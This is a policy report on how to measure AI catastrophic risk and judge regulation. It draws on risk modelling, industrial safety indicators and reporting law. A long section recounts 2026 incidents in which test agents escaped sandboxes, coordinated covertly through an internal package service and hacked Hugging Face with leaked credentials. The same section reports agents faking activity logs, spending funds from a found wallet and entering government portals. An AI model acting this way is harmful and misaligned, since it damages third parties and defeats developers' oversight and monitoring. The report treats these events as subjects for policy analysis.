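1. Choose scenarios that represent the range of possible attackers, targets and methods.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
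3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick measurable signs of what AI adds, such as scores on a relevant test.
5. Ask experts how far a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing repeatedly from the range that the experts gave for each quantity, to get a range for the total risk.

A simplified example shows how the annual risk of catastrophe with and without a law could be estimated. If 20 groups each attempt a biological attack once every ten years on average, and 1% of attempts succeed, the risk is 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02, or 2% a year. If the law requires a filter that halves the success rate, the risk falls to 1%. With only two such groups, the risks are 0.2% and 0.1%, and ten years without a catastrophe give a likelihood ratio of just 1.01 in favor of the law working. The law halves the risk in both cases,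 but the strength of the evidence for it depends on the number of groups, which intelligence agencies may not know.

The estimated risk also depends on how the steps of an attack are related. If an attack has two difficult stages and attackers get through each 10% of the time, the chance of completing both is 1% if the stages are independent. If the same skill decides both, it could be close to 10%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. It compares Murray's method with Bayesian networks, which represent how the chance of one event depends on others. A network can handle the two-stage problem better, but it needs many more estimates from experts, and few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons well enough to give them.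 Some researchers use language models in place of the experts, which makes estimates cheaper but relies on AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems.

Carpenter and co-authors worry more about scenarios that nobody has thought of. In their proposal, one team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams then repeat the process with new stories. The precedent is an exercise in which the American terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It is only a partial precedent, because the insurers were asked to estimate the cost of the attack but not its probability.

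Insurers at least stand to lose money if they are wrong. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance markets gather information well and can adjust as they learn more about a risk. Trout also notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win market share. If a catastrophe happens once in 50 years on average, an insurer that charged far too little to cover it would still face no claims in about 82% of decades, so the market might take a long time to correct the price.

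### The objection that nobody can check the estimates

Flood forecasters can check their models against flood records. Jackson and co-authors point out that AI risk modellers have no such record of catastrophes, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models.

The workshop suggested some partial checks. Modellers can vary one input at a time to find out which ones change the result, test whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same with different experts, or validate one part of a model where data exist. They can also build several models on different assumptions and look for agreement. These checks can expose a fragile model, but a model can pass all of them and still be wrong by a factor of ten, especially if everyone who supplied the inputs shares the same mistaken belief. *Dark Speculation* concedes that without an observed catastrophe there is "no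 reality check". But it assumes in its mathematics that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which nobody can confirm.

A risk model includes only the scenarios that its builders chose, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and co-authors think that such models can still be useful for comparing safeguards, since two models might give different estimates of expected damage but rank the safeguards in the same order. That is probably the best use for them at present. But a ranking is not enough to work out how strongly years without a catastrophe support the claim that the rules work, because the likelihood ratio depends on the absolute difference between a and b.

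### Records that only survivors can read

Nobody can study a historical record that includes human extinction, because nobody would be left to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate the most destructive risks. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humans survive such an eruption only 10% of the time. Among the histories in which humans survive, the share with an eruption is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. Survivors who estimated the chance of an eruption from their own record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

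Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, and that this cancels the bias Ćirković and co-authors describe. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is almost no evidence about the diet. It would be strong evidence if the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100. Snyder-Beattie and co-authors also found the bias to be limited. In their simplest model it changed the upper bound on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, and it became severe only if intelligent observers were very unlikely to have appeared early.

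Thomas's argument seems stronger, since an evaluator should use all the evidence, including the fact of being alive. The dispute matters little for most AI rules, because an attack that kills 50 people, or even a million, leaves plenty of people to record it, and the correction factor is then almost exactly 1. It bears only on rules against extinction. If Ćirković and co-authors are right, ten years without a catastrophe are no evidence about such a rule, but in the worked example those years were worth only 2.5 percentage points even without the correction.

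### What quiet years can rule out

Quiet years are much better evidence against claims of very high risk. If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% a year and another at 1%, five quiet years have a probability of 3% on the higher forecast and 95% on the lower one, a likelihood ratio of about 30 in favour of the lower forecast. Murray and co-authors similarly point out that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. The bound is loose, though, because a rate of 30% a year would still leave a 5% chance of ten quiet years.

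*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for combining expert judgement with limited data. In a simple version, the evaluator starts with an exponential distribution over the yearly rate of catastrophes, with mean m. After T years without a catastrophe, the mean falls to 1 ÷ (1/m + T).

| Estimated yearly rate at the start | Estimate after ten quiet years |
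|---|---|
| 20% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 1.7% |
| 0.2% | 0.196% |

After a decade without a catastrophe, someone who started with a risk estimate of 20% should cut it by two thirds, while someone who started at 0.2% has almost no reason to change theirs. The estimates of people who disagree about AI risk should therefore converge as such years pass, mostly because the more worried people lower theirs.

That still does not show that the law reduced the risk. The forecaster who predicted a 50% yearly risk might say that the prediction was right for a world without the law, and that the law cut the risk to 1%. A sceptic might say that the risk was 1% all along. Quiet years are equally likely under both accounts, so we cannot tell which is right, however many quiet years we observe.

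More frequent events could show that the rules work. Suppose that precursors, lesser events that could have become catastrophes if further defences had failed, happen 20 times a year without the law and 10 times a year with it. A single year with 10 precursors gives a likelihood ratio of about 21 in favour of the law, roughly as much evidence as 300 years without a catastrophe. But this evidence applies to catastrophes only if the law reduces both them and precursors for the same reasons.

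## How do nuclear, aviation and process safety measure risk between disasters?

Refineries, nuclear plants and airlines rarely have disasters, so they measure risk by counting smaller failures and checking whether their defences still work. These measures are fairly good at revealing neglected equipment and badly run sites, but the evidence that they predict disasters is much weaker. They also depend on knowledge and institutions that mostly don't exist for AI.

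A lagging indicator counts failures or harms that have already happened. A leading indicator measures whether defences are in place and working before any harm occurs. Either kind can track the wrong hazard, as happened at BP's Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The level gauge gave a false reading, a high-level alarm failed, and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

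The refinery's injury rates had looked good. An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, so a refinery could halve them without repairing any alarms. A leading indicator can also track the wrong risk. For example, the share of staff trained to use ladders doesn't help predict whether a tower will overflow.

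### One barrier, two indicators and a tolerance

HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254, is a British guide that ties each indicator to a particular barrier against a major accident. Its worked example is a site that stores flammable and toxic liquids in 160 tanks. For the risk of overfilling, the method goes as follows:

1. **Hazard:** staff pump too much liquid into a tank.
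2. **Barrier:** instruments measure the level, and alarms sound when it gets too high.
3. **Desired outcome:** the instruments and alarms correctly show when conditions exceed safe limits.
4. **Lagging indicator:** the number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail, either in use or during a test.
5. **Leading indicators:** the percentage of tests completed on schedule, and the percentage of repairs completed on schedule.
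6. **Tolerance:** the point at which a shortfall goes to senior management.

Suppose 200 tests are due in a quarter and the tolerance is 95%. Staff complete 180 tests, or 90%, so senior managers must find out why. Nine of the 180 instruments fail, and each failure needs its own investigation. If staff had completed only 100 tests, they would probably have found about five failures. The lagging indicator would then have looked better because staff had done less work, but the leading indicator would have fallen to 50%.

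HSE advises that the management team set the tolerance, rather than the person responsible for the tests, who might prefer a lenient one. It also suggests that if tests and repairs are on schedule but alarms keep failing, the barrier itself probably doesn't work. If the leading indicators are poor but nothing fails, they probably measure something too loosely related to the barrier, such as general induction training instead of competence at a particular task.

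HSE left out some obvious indicators because the events they would count were too rare. Fires caused by faulty electrical equipment, for instance, would be a poor routine indicator even on a site full of flammable liquids. HSE also preferred counting failed alarms to counting overfilled tanks, since an alarm can fail many times before a tank overflows.

### Counting leaks by their consequences

After Texas City, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to develop shared indicators. The union left the drafting committee in August 2009 in protest at its balance of members, according to a CSB presentation. API published the result, *Recommended Practice 754*, in April 2010. It has four tiers, with the most serious events at the top.

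| Tier | What a company counts | Who defines it | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences, such as a death, an official evacuation or at least $100,000 in fire damage | API | Public reporting |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences, such as an injury that needs medical treatment or at least $2,500 in fire damage | API | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as pressure rising beyond a safe limit | The company | Internal |
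| 4 | Failures of management and operating discipline, such as overdue inspections | The company | Internal |

A leak can also count as a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event because of its size, even if nobody is hurt. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) sets the thresholds for outdoor leaks of flammable gas at 500 kg within an hour for Tier 1 and 50 kg for Tier 2. For the most toxic substances, the thresholds are 5 kg and 0.5 kg.

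To compare sites of different sizes, companies divide the number of events by hours worked and multiply by 200,000, roughly the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with three Tier 1 events in two million hours has a rate of 0.3. API excludes hours spent on major construction because including them would lower the rate without making the plant safer.

Participating companies send their figures to API each year, and API publishes industry totals. Nobody outside the company is obliged to act when a threshold is crossed. The public is least likely to see the Tier 3 and 4 indicators, which come closest to early warnings.

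### Colour bands at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) links its indicators more directly to its own actions. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, in use since 2000, plant operators submit quarterly data, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, safety system failures, reactor coolant leaks and performance in emergency drills. NRC inspectors check the data, according to the agency's *ROP Framework*, and the NRC publishes most of the results.

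The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each indicator a colour. Where possible, it bases the boundaries between colours on the risk of core damage, in which the reactor fuel overheats and may release radioactive material. *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (NRC, 2024) explains how the agency chose these boundaries.

| Boundary | Basis | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|
| Green to white | About 95% of plants had historical results in the green band | The NRC may increase oversight |
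| White to yellow | The yearly chance of core damage rises by about 1 in 100,000 | The NRC must take specified action |
| Yellow to red | The yearly chance rises by about 1 in 10,000 | The plant has lost an unacceptable amount of its safety margin |

NRC staff found the two upper boundaries by changing the inputs to risk models of existing plants. For example, they could raise the number of unplanned shutdowns in a model until the calculated annual chance of core damage had increased by 1 in 100,000. For some indicators with no clear relation to the modelled risk, staff based the boundaries on existing safety rules or professional judgement, and left out some of the upper bands.

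The NRC combines these colours with those for inspection findings in an "action matrix". The matrix has five main columns, from "Licensee Response", in which the operator deals with minor problems under normal inspection, to "Unacceptable Performance". As results worsen, the agency adds inspections, and it can eventually suspend the operating licence. Operators therefore know in advance roughly what a bad result will lead to.

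### How close did an event come to core damage?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme treats smaller events at nuclear plants as partly completed accidents. The commission set it up in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Its main purpose is to estimate risk across the industry, while the Reactor Oversight Process deals with individual plants.

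If something disrupts a plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, analysts calculate the chance that core damage would follow, given what happened and which equipment was out of action. If a safety system is broken but nothing else happens, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted:

added probability ≈ (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × years the fault lasted

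Suppose a plant's normal rate of core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year, and it rises to 5 in 100,000 when a backup diesel generator is broken. If the generator stays broken for 94 days, the added probability of core damage is 0.00004 × 94/365, or about 1 in 100,000. NRC staff generally count an event as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it adds at least 1 in 1,000, so this event would be a precursor but not a significant one.

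In the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), analysts screened 165 event reports, studied 24 closely and found nine precursors. They added a tenth from an inspection finding, for which the operator had filed no event report. One of the ten was a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant, which carried a 4 in a million chance of core damage.

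A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a slightly higher chance, 6 in a million, but did not count as a precursor because the plant's threshold for disruptions was 18 in a million. This threshold varies by plant and can be higher than 1 in a million, so the yearly number of precursors includes events judged against different thresholds.

Counting precursors also hides how much their risk differs. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. To an evaluator who tracked only the count, removing those two would have looked like an improvement of less than 3%.

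Norway's offshore regulator has measured risk between disasters since about 2000 through a yearly study of risk trends. Companies report events such as gas leaks, loss of control of a well and ships on a collision course with a platform. The regulator weights each type by the deaths it could be expected to cause, adds up the results and adjusts for the amount of activity.

In a made-up example, ten small leaks have a weight of 0.002 expected deaths each and one well incident has a weight of 0.05, for a total of 0.07. If the next year has 15 small leaks and no well incident, the number of events rises from 11 to 15, but the weighted total falls to 0.03. The regulator also collects test results for barriers such as gas detectors and shutdown valves. It uses the figures to follow trends and set priorities, and no fixed threshold triggers a penalty.

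### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood the approach instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. The crew reported the incident to their airline, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

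The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which can't punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and warn the aviation authorities and airlines about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it didn't involve a crime or an accident.

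Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports could mean more danger or more willingness to report. Airlines therefore also analyse the data that aircraft record on every flight, which reveal mistakes that nobody reported. For example, software might flag a plane descending faster than 1,000 feet a minute close to the ground. If many crews exceed the limit at one airport, their reports can explain why, and the airline can change its training or ask the authorities to change the approach. In the United States, these programmes are voluntary, and the FAA generally may not use the data to punish pilots except for criminal or deliberate acts.

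### Do these indicators predict disasters?

The Dulles near miss was a very good predictor because the second crew made the same mistake at the same place. Predicting accidents from general indicators is harder, and the most direct evidence on whether it works comes from the NRC.

When the NRC designed its system, staff compared the indicators with earlier ratings of 17 reactors. The indicators generally separated the best plants from the worst but were less effective at telling average plants apart. Staff also tested an indicator for radioactive releases on 17 sites. All six good performers stayed in the green band, but so did seven of the 11 poor performers.

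Unplanned power changes and safety system failures were the two indicators that agreed best with the ratings, although staff could not tie either one directly to the calculated risk of core damage. A crude measure of how often things go wrong may therefore be a better indicator of how well a plant is run than a measure tied directly to calculated risk.

These comparisons used the agency's own opinions of the plants because there were far too few later accidents to use instead. Davis-Besse in Ohio was one of the plants rated average. In 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC classed the plant's condition as a significant precursor, but none of the agency's performance indicators measured such corrosion directly. The agency says it expects a few serious events to happen with little or no warning from its indicators,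 so it also relies on inspections.

I would be wary of any claim that these systems forecast disasters. They are more useful for telling managers and inspectors where to look.

### When everything is green

By 2025, 90 of the 95 American reactors were in the top performance category and the other five were in the second, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A rating that nearly every plant achieves does little to show which plants might be getting worse, though the high ratings may reflect real safety. The NRC considered replacing all its indicators but decided against it, partly because the industry pointed out that staff already had access to other plant data. It now plans to review the indicators one at a time.

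Meanwhile, the NRC has used the good results to justify fewer inspections. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60% over 25 years and that unplanned shutdowns had roughly halved. Inspection findings and indicators worse than green had fallen by about 70%. In March 2026 the commission approved a leaner programme. Together with related changes, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

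The argument is reasonable if the plants became safer, and King attributes much of the fall in findings to plant modifications. But if inspections helped cause the improvement, cutting them could undo some of it. The effect of oversight is also unclear in Hunter, who treats the absence of a rising trend in precursors from 2015 to 2024 as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective. We would also expect a flat trend if oversight had made no difference and nothing else had changed.

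With an average of 7.4 precursors a year, chance alone would produce ten or more in about one year in five, so it could take many years to confirm that the average had risen by a third. Fewer inspections might also lead the NRC to discover fewer precursors.

When an indicator has consequences, people also have a reason to improve the figure instead of the plant. A company can label a leak as smaller than it was, or time its maintenance so that a fault falls outside the definition. If managers punish shutdowns, operators may hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. Even without dishonesty, the rules can reward a superficial recovery. At one time, an indicator stopped counting in the NRC's action matrix if it returned to green before the follow-up inspection was complete. According to Power Magazine, staff warned that this could happen without the operator fixing the problem, and proposed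 counting the non-green result until the inspection was finished.

### What AI has and what it lacks

Accident sequences for AI are only partly known. Security experts know the usual stages of a cyberattack, and biologists can list the steps needed to make a weapon. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model might escape human control, or measured failure rates for each defence. Suppose that an AI agent gets out of a test environment and staff stop it. To calculate how close this came to catastrophe, an analyst would need the probability that every remaining defence would have failed. If experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the event could be anything from a very significant precursor to barely a precursor by the NRC's standards.

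AI mostly lacks stable equipment because developers replace models so often. Indicators of company routines, such as how quickly staff fix known faults, should therefore stay useful for longer than indicators of a particular model's behaviour.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had enough similar plants to set a boundary at the level that about 95% of them had achieved. That method makes no sense with only five or six frontier AI developers. But a single model may handle millions of tasks a day, which gives its developer far more observations than any reactor operator has. Those observations are not independent, because copies of a model share weaknesses, so a trick that gets past one copy's safeguards will probably work on the rest.

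AI is only beginning to get a trusted collector of safety data. Developers hold nearly all the data, while NRC inspectors work at every American nuclear plant and NASA receives aviation reports without being able to punish anyone. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports and risk summaries from developers, but it has nothing like resident inspectors. Even a capable regulator may not collect data steadily. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the NRC rated its completion of routine inspections red that year because a government shutdown had interrupted them.

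The last of these gaps seems the easiest to close, because governments can create a data collector by law but can't get a reliable failure rate that way.

### What an AI developer could count

Researchers have started to adapt these methods to AI. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose pairing key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model or its use has become, with key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. A developer would decide beforehand how well the safeguards must work if a risk indicator reaches a certain level. For instance, a model that scores above a set level on a hacking test might not be released until its filter blocks 99% of skilled attempts at misuse.

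Pairing risk and control helps a developer decide how strong a safeguard should be. HSE's method, which pairs leading and lagging indicators, checks whether a safeguard already in place keeps working. AI developers need both methods. The table applies HSE's method to some AI safeguards, with indicators that are illustrative and don't come from an existing standard.

| Safeguard | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator | How the figures could mislead |
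|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | Share of agent activity that is monitored | Harmful actions that the monitor missed | The unmonitored 1% could include the riskiest work |
| Filter against weapons questions | Share of planned attack tests completed on time | Bypasses found in tests or in real use | Finding fewer could mean that fewer people looked |
| Repair of known bypasses | Share closed within seven days | Closed bypasses that work again | Staff might block one wording and leave the method open |
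| Protection against model theft | Share of staff access rights reviewed on time | Cases of unauthorised access | A skilled thief might leave no trace |
| Emergency stop for agents | Share of surprise drills in which staff stop an agent in time | Real cases in which they were too slow | Drills may be easier than a real emergency |

The repair row shows how a tolerance could work. Suppose a developer requires its staff to close 95% of known bypasses within seven days. In one month they close 36 out of 40 in time, or 90%, so the shortfall is reported to the board. If three of those 36 bypasses later work again with slightly different wording, some of the repairs were poor. A regulator that saw only the 90% figure would push the developer to work faster, which might lead to more poor repairs.

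Incident rates for AI agents need as much care as those for refineries. If a monitor misses 40 harmful actions in ten million agent tasks, the rate is four per million. The developer could halve that rate by running another ten million trivial tasks, even if the dangerous work stayed the same. A fairer measure would count only tasks in which the agent had enough access to cause serious damage.

API's tiers suggest that an outside body could define the most serious events, so that companies can't each choose what counts, while AI developers design detailed indicators for their own safeguards. Developers should also share at least some of those indicators with a regulator or an independent auditor. Refineries can keep theirs internal and still have public figures on leaks, but nobody yet knows which public count would serve the same purpose for AI catastrophes.

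## What can AI incidents and near misses show about regulation?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.) California's emergency office said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. An evaluator who relied on the state's count of critical safety incidents would therefore miss the best-known case so far of frontier models acting outside their developer's control.

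### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the hack to training runs that began in May and June, for research models that the company did not plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In many of the runs, OpenAI had not given them internet access or a way to contact each other, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and the service became an improvised message board. On 26 May an agent used the same service to send requests to the internet.

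An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

In ExploitGym, the test behind the hack, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. Over the next few days agents exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. Many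 already had the right answer but had read that the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the hack did not raise these agents' scores.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and staff connected the two events a day later. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

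### Why California did not count it

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
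- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can apply before any harm occurs. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, shortly before the bill became law, the committee noted that amendments to satisfy opponents had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Before those amendments, the theft of a model or a loss of control would presumably have counted even if nobody was hurt.

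Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the hack could count only as deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that it met every condition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve the task. The exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited. KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, interprets the exception as covering the test OpenAI was running, but the narrower reading fits the statute's wording better.

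Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports, though OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Two weeks after he spoke, the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published some of the best evidence. They reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception. A developer has only 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and may not know by then whether it meets all the conditions. As Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports should produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is due.

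A wider definition might have made a difference, but only if somebody had acted on the resulting report. If SB 53 had covered any unauthorised internet access by a frontier model, the team's discovery of such access in late May would have started the 15-day reporting period. The state would then have received a report by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. According to the text of the reporting section on the legal database CounselStack, a report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The emergency office must review the report and may pass it to other parts of government.

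State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. SB 1047 would also have required annual audits and a way to shut models down. Those requirements might have done more than a report, but nobody can now test whether they would have stopped the agents.

### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face hack well, but it seems to leave out agents that disable their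 own developer's monitoring, because no outside party is involved. OpenAI reported such a case in October, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The request may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites an expert who thinks smaller competitors would find the new duties harder to afford. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

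California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and unlawful business practices, and its public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and deceived the public about its safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes, make the company give up profits from the practices, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

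It will be hard to credit SB 53 with any later improvement in how OpenAI contains its test models, because the lawsuit, the embarrassment of the hack and a subpoena that the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced in August could also have caused it. OpenAI had already announced stricter isolation and more monitoring by 26 August, before California sued.

### The other incidents of 2026

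Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October. They ranged from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June. The four most recently published cases all happened in June, and OpenAI did not discover three of them until August or September. In one, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

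Australia's government learned of a similar breach 84 days after it happened. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public as well as public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The public heard about the breach from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, some two weeks after the agency did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government.

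In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in May, but OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

The published list may be far from complete. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that figure and the list of 19 used the same definition, OpenAI had published less than a quarter of its cases, but the definitions may well differ. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also identified 19 events in its own hacking tests, but the match is a coincidence, since only two of those events involved an OpenAI model.

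### How reports can rise while incidents fall

The number of reported incidents is the product of four things: how much people use the models, how often the models fail per use, what share of failures somebody detects, and what share of detected failures the developer reports. A rise in reports could come from any of them, and a law might both reduce failures and improve reporting.

In this invented example, a reporting law takes effect between the two years:

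| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 | down 20% |
| Share reported | 30% | 60% | doubled |
| Reports | 30 | 48 | up 60% |
| Agent tasks | 1 million | 2 million | doubled |
| True incidents per million tasks | 100 | 40 | down 60% |
| Reports per million tasks | 30 | 24 | down 20% |

Dividing the number of reports by the number of tasks correctly shows an improvement in this case, but it hides most of it. Someone who looked only at the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the law had made things worse.

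The opposite mistake, reading a fall in reports as a fall in incidents, is more dangerous. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 while the share reported drops from 60% to 30%, reports fall from 60 to 45 and the law looks like a success. Companies have some reason to become less candid. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosures against it, and Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting the most open companies attract the most scrutiny. When KQED wrote about the hack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Other developers' models could have escaped without being disclosed, and Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards.

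At least three of the four factors seem to have changed at OpenAI during 2026, and a simple count of incidents could not separate these changes. Failures became more common in at least one setting, as severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents increased over a training run that contributed to the main model in the hack. Detection improved because staff rechecked old records with better monitoring tools, tuned using what they had learned from the hack. Reporting changed on 16 September, when OpenAI adopted a disclosure framework that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

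Late discovery also distorts the trend. Publication of OpenAI's cases surged in September and October, although most of the cases occurred in May and June. The problem may have eased over the summer, since OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. But the company took two or three months to discover several of the June cases, so by mid-October it might not yet have found many of those from August.

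### Deadlines and definitions

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days and, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Arnold and Llerena note that New York, California and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way, so the RAISE Act's shorter deadline would not have produced a report on the Hugging Face hack.

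The reporting deadlines in all three states also don't cover the time between an incident and its discovery. SB 53's deadline runs only from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report it months after it happened and still meet the deadline. An evaluator should therefore record when the incident happened, when the developer found it and when the regulator heard. For the Medicare breach, the first and last dates are public and are 84 days apart.

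The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Hugging Face hack seems close to a security breach, but the takeover of the German wiki fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. European and Californian totals will therefore differ even if both regulators receive every required report. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must send legislators a yearly summary. The total for 2026 could be zero even though every incident described above took place.

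### What public databases can measure

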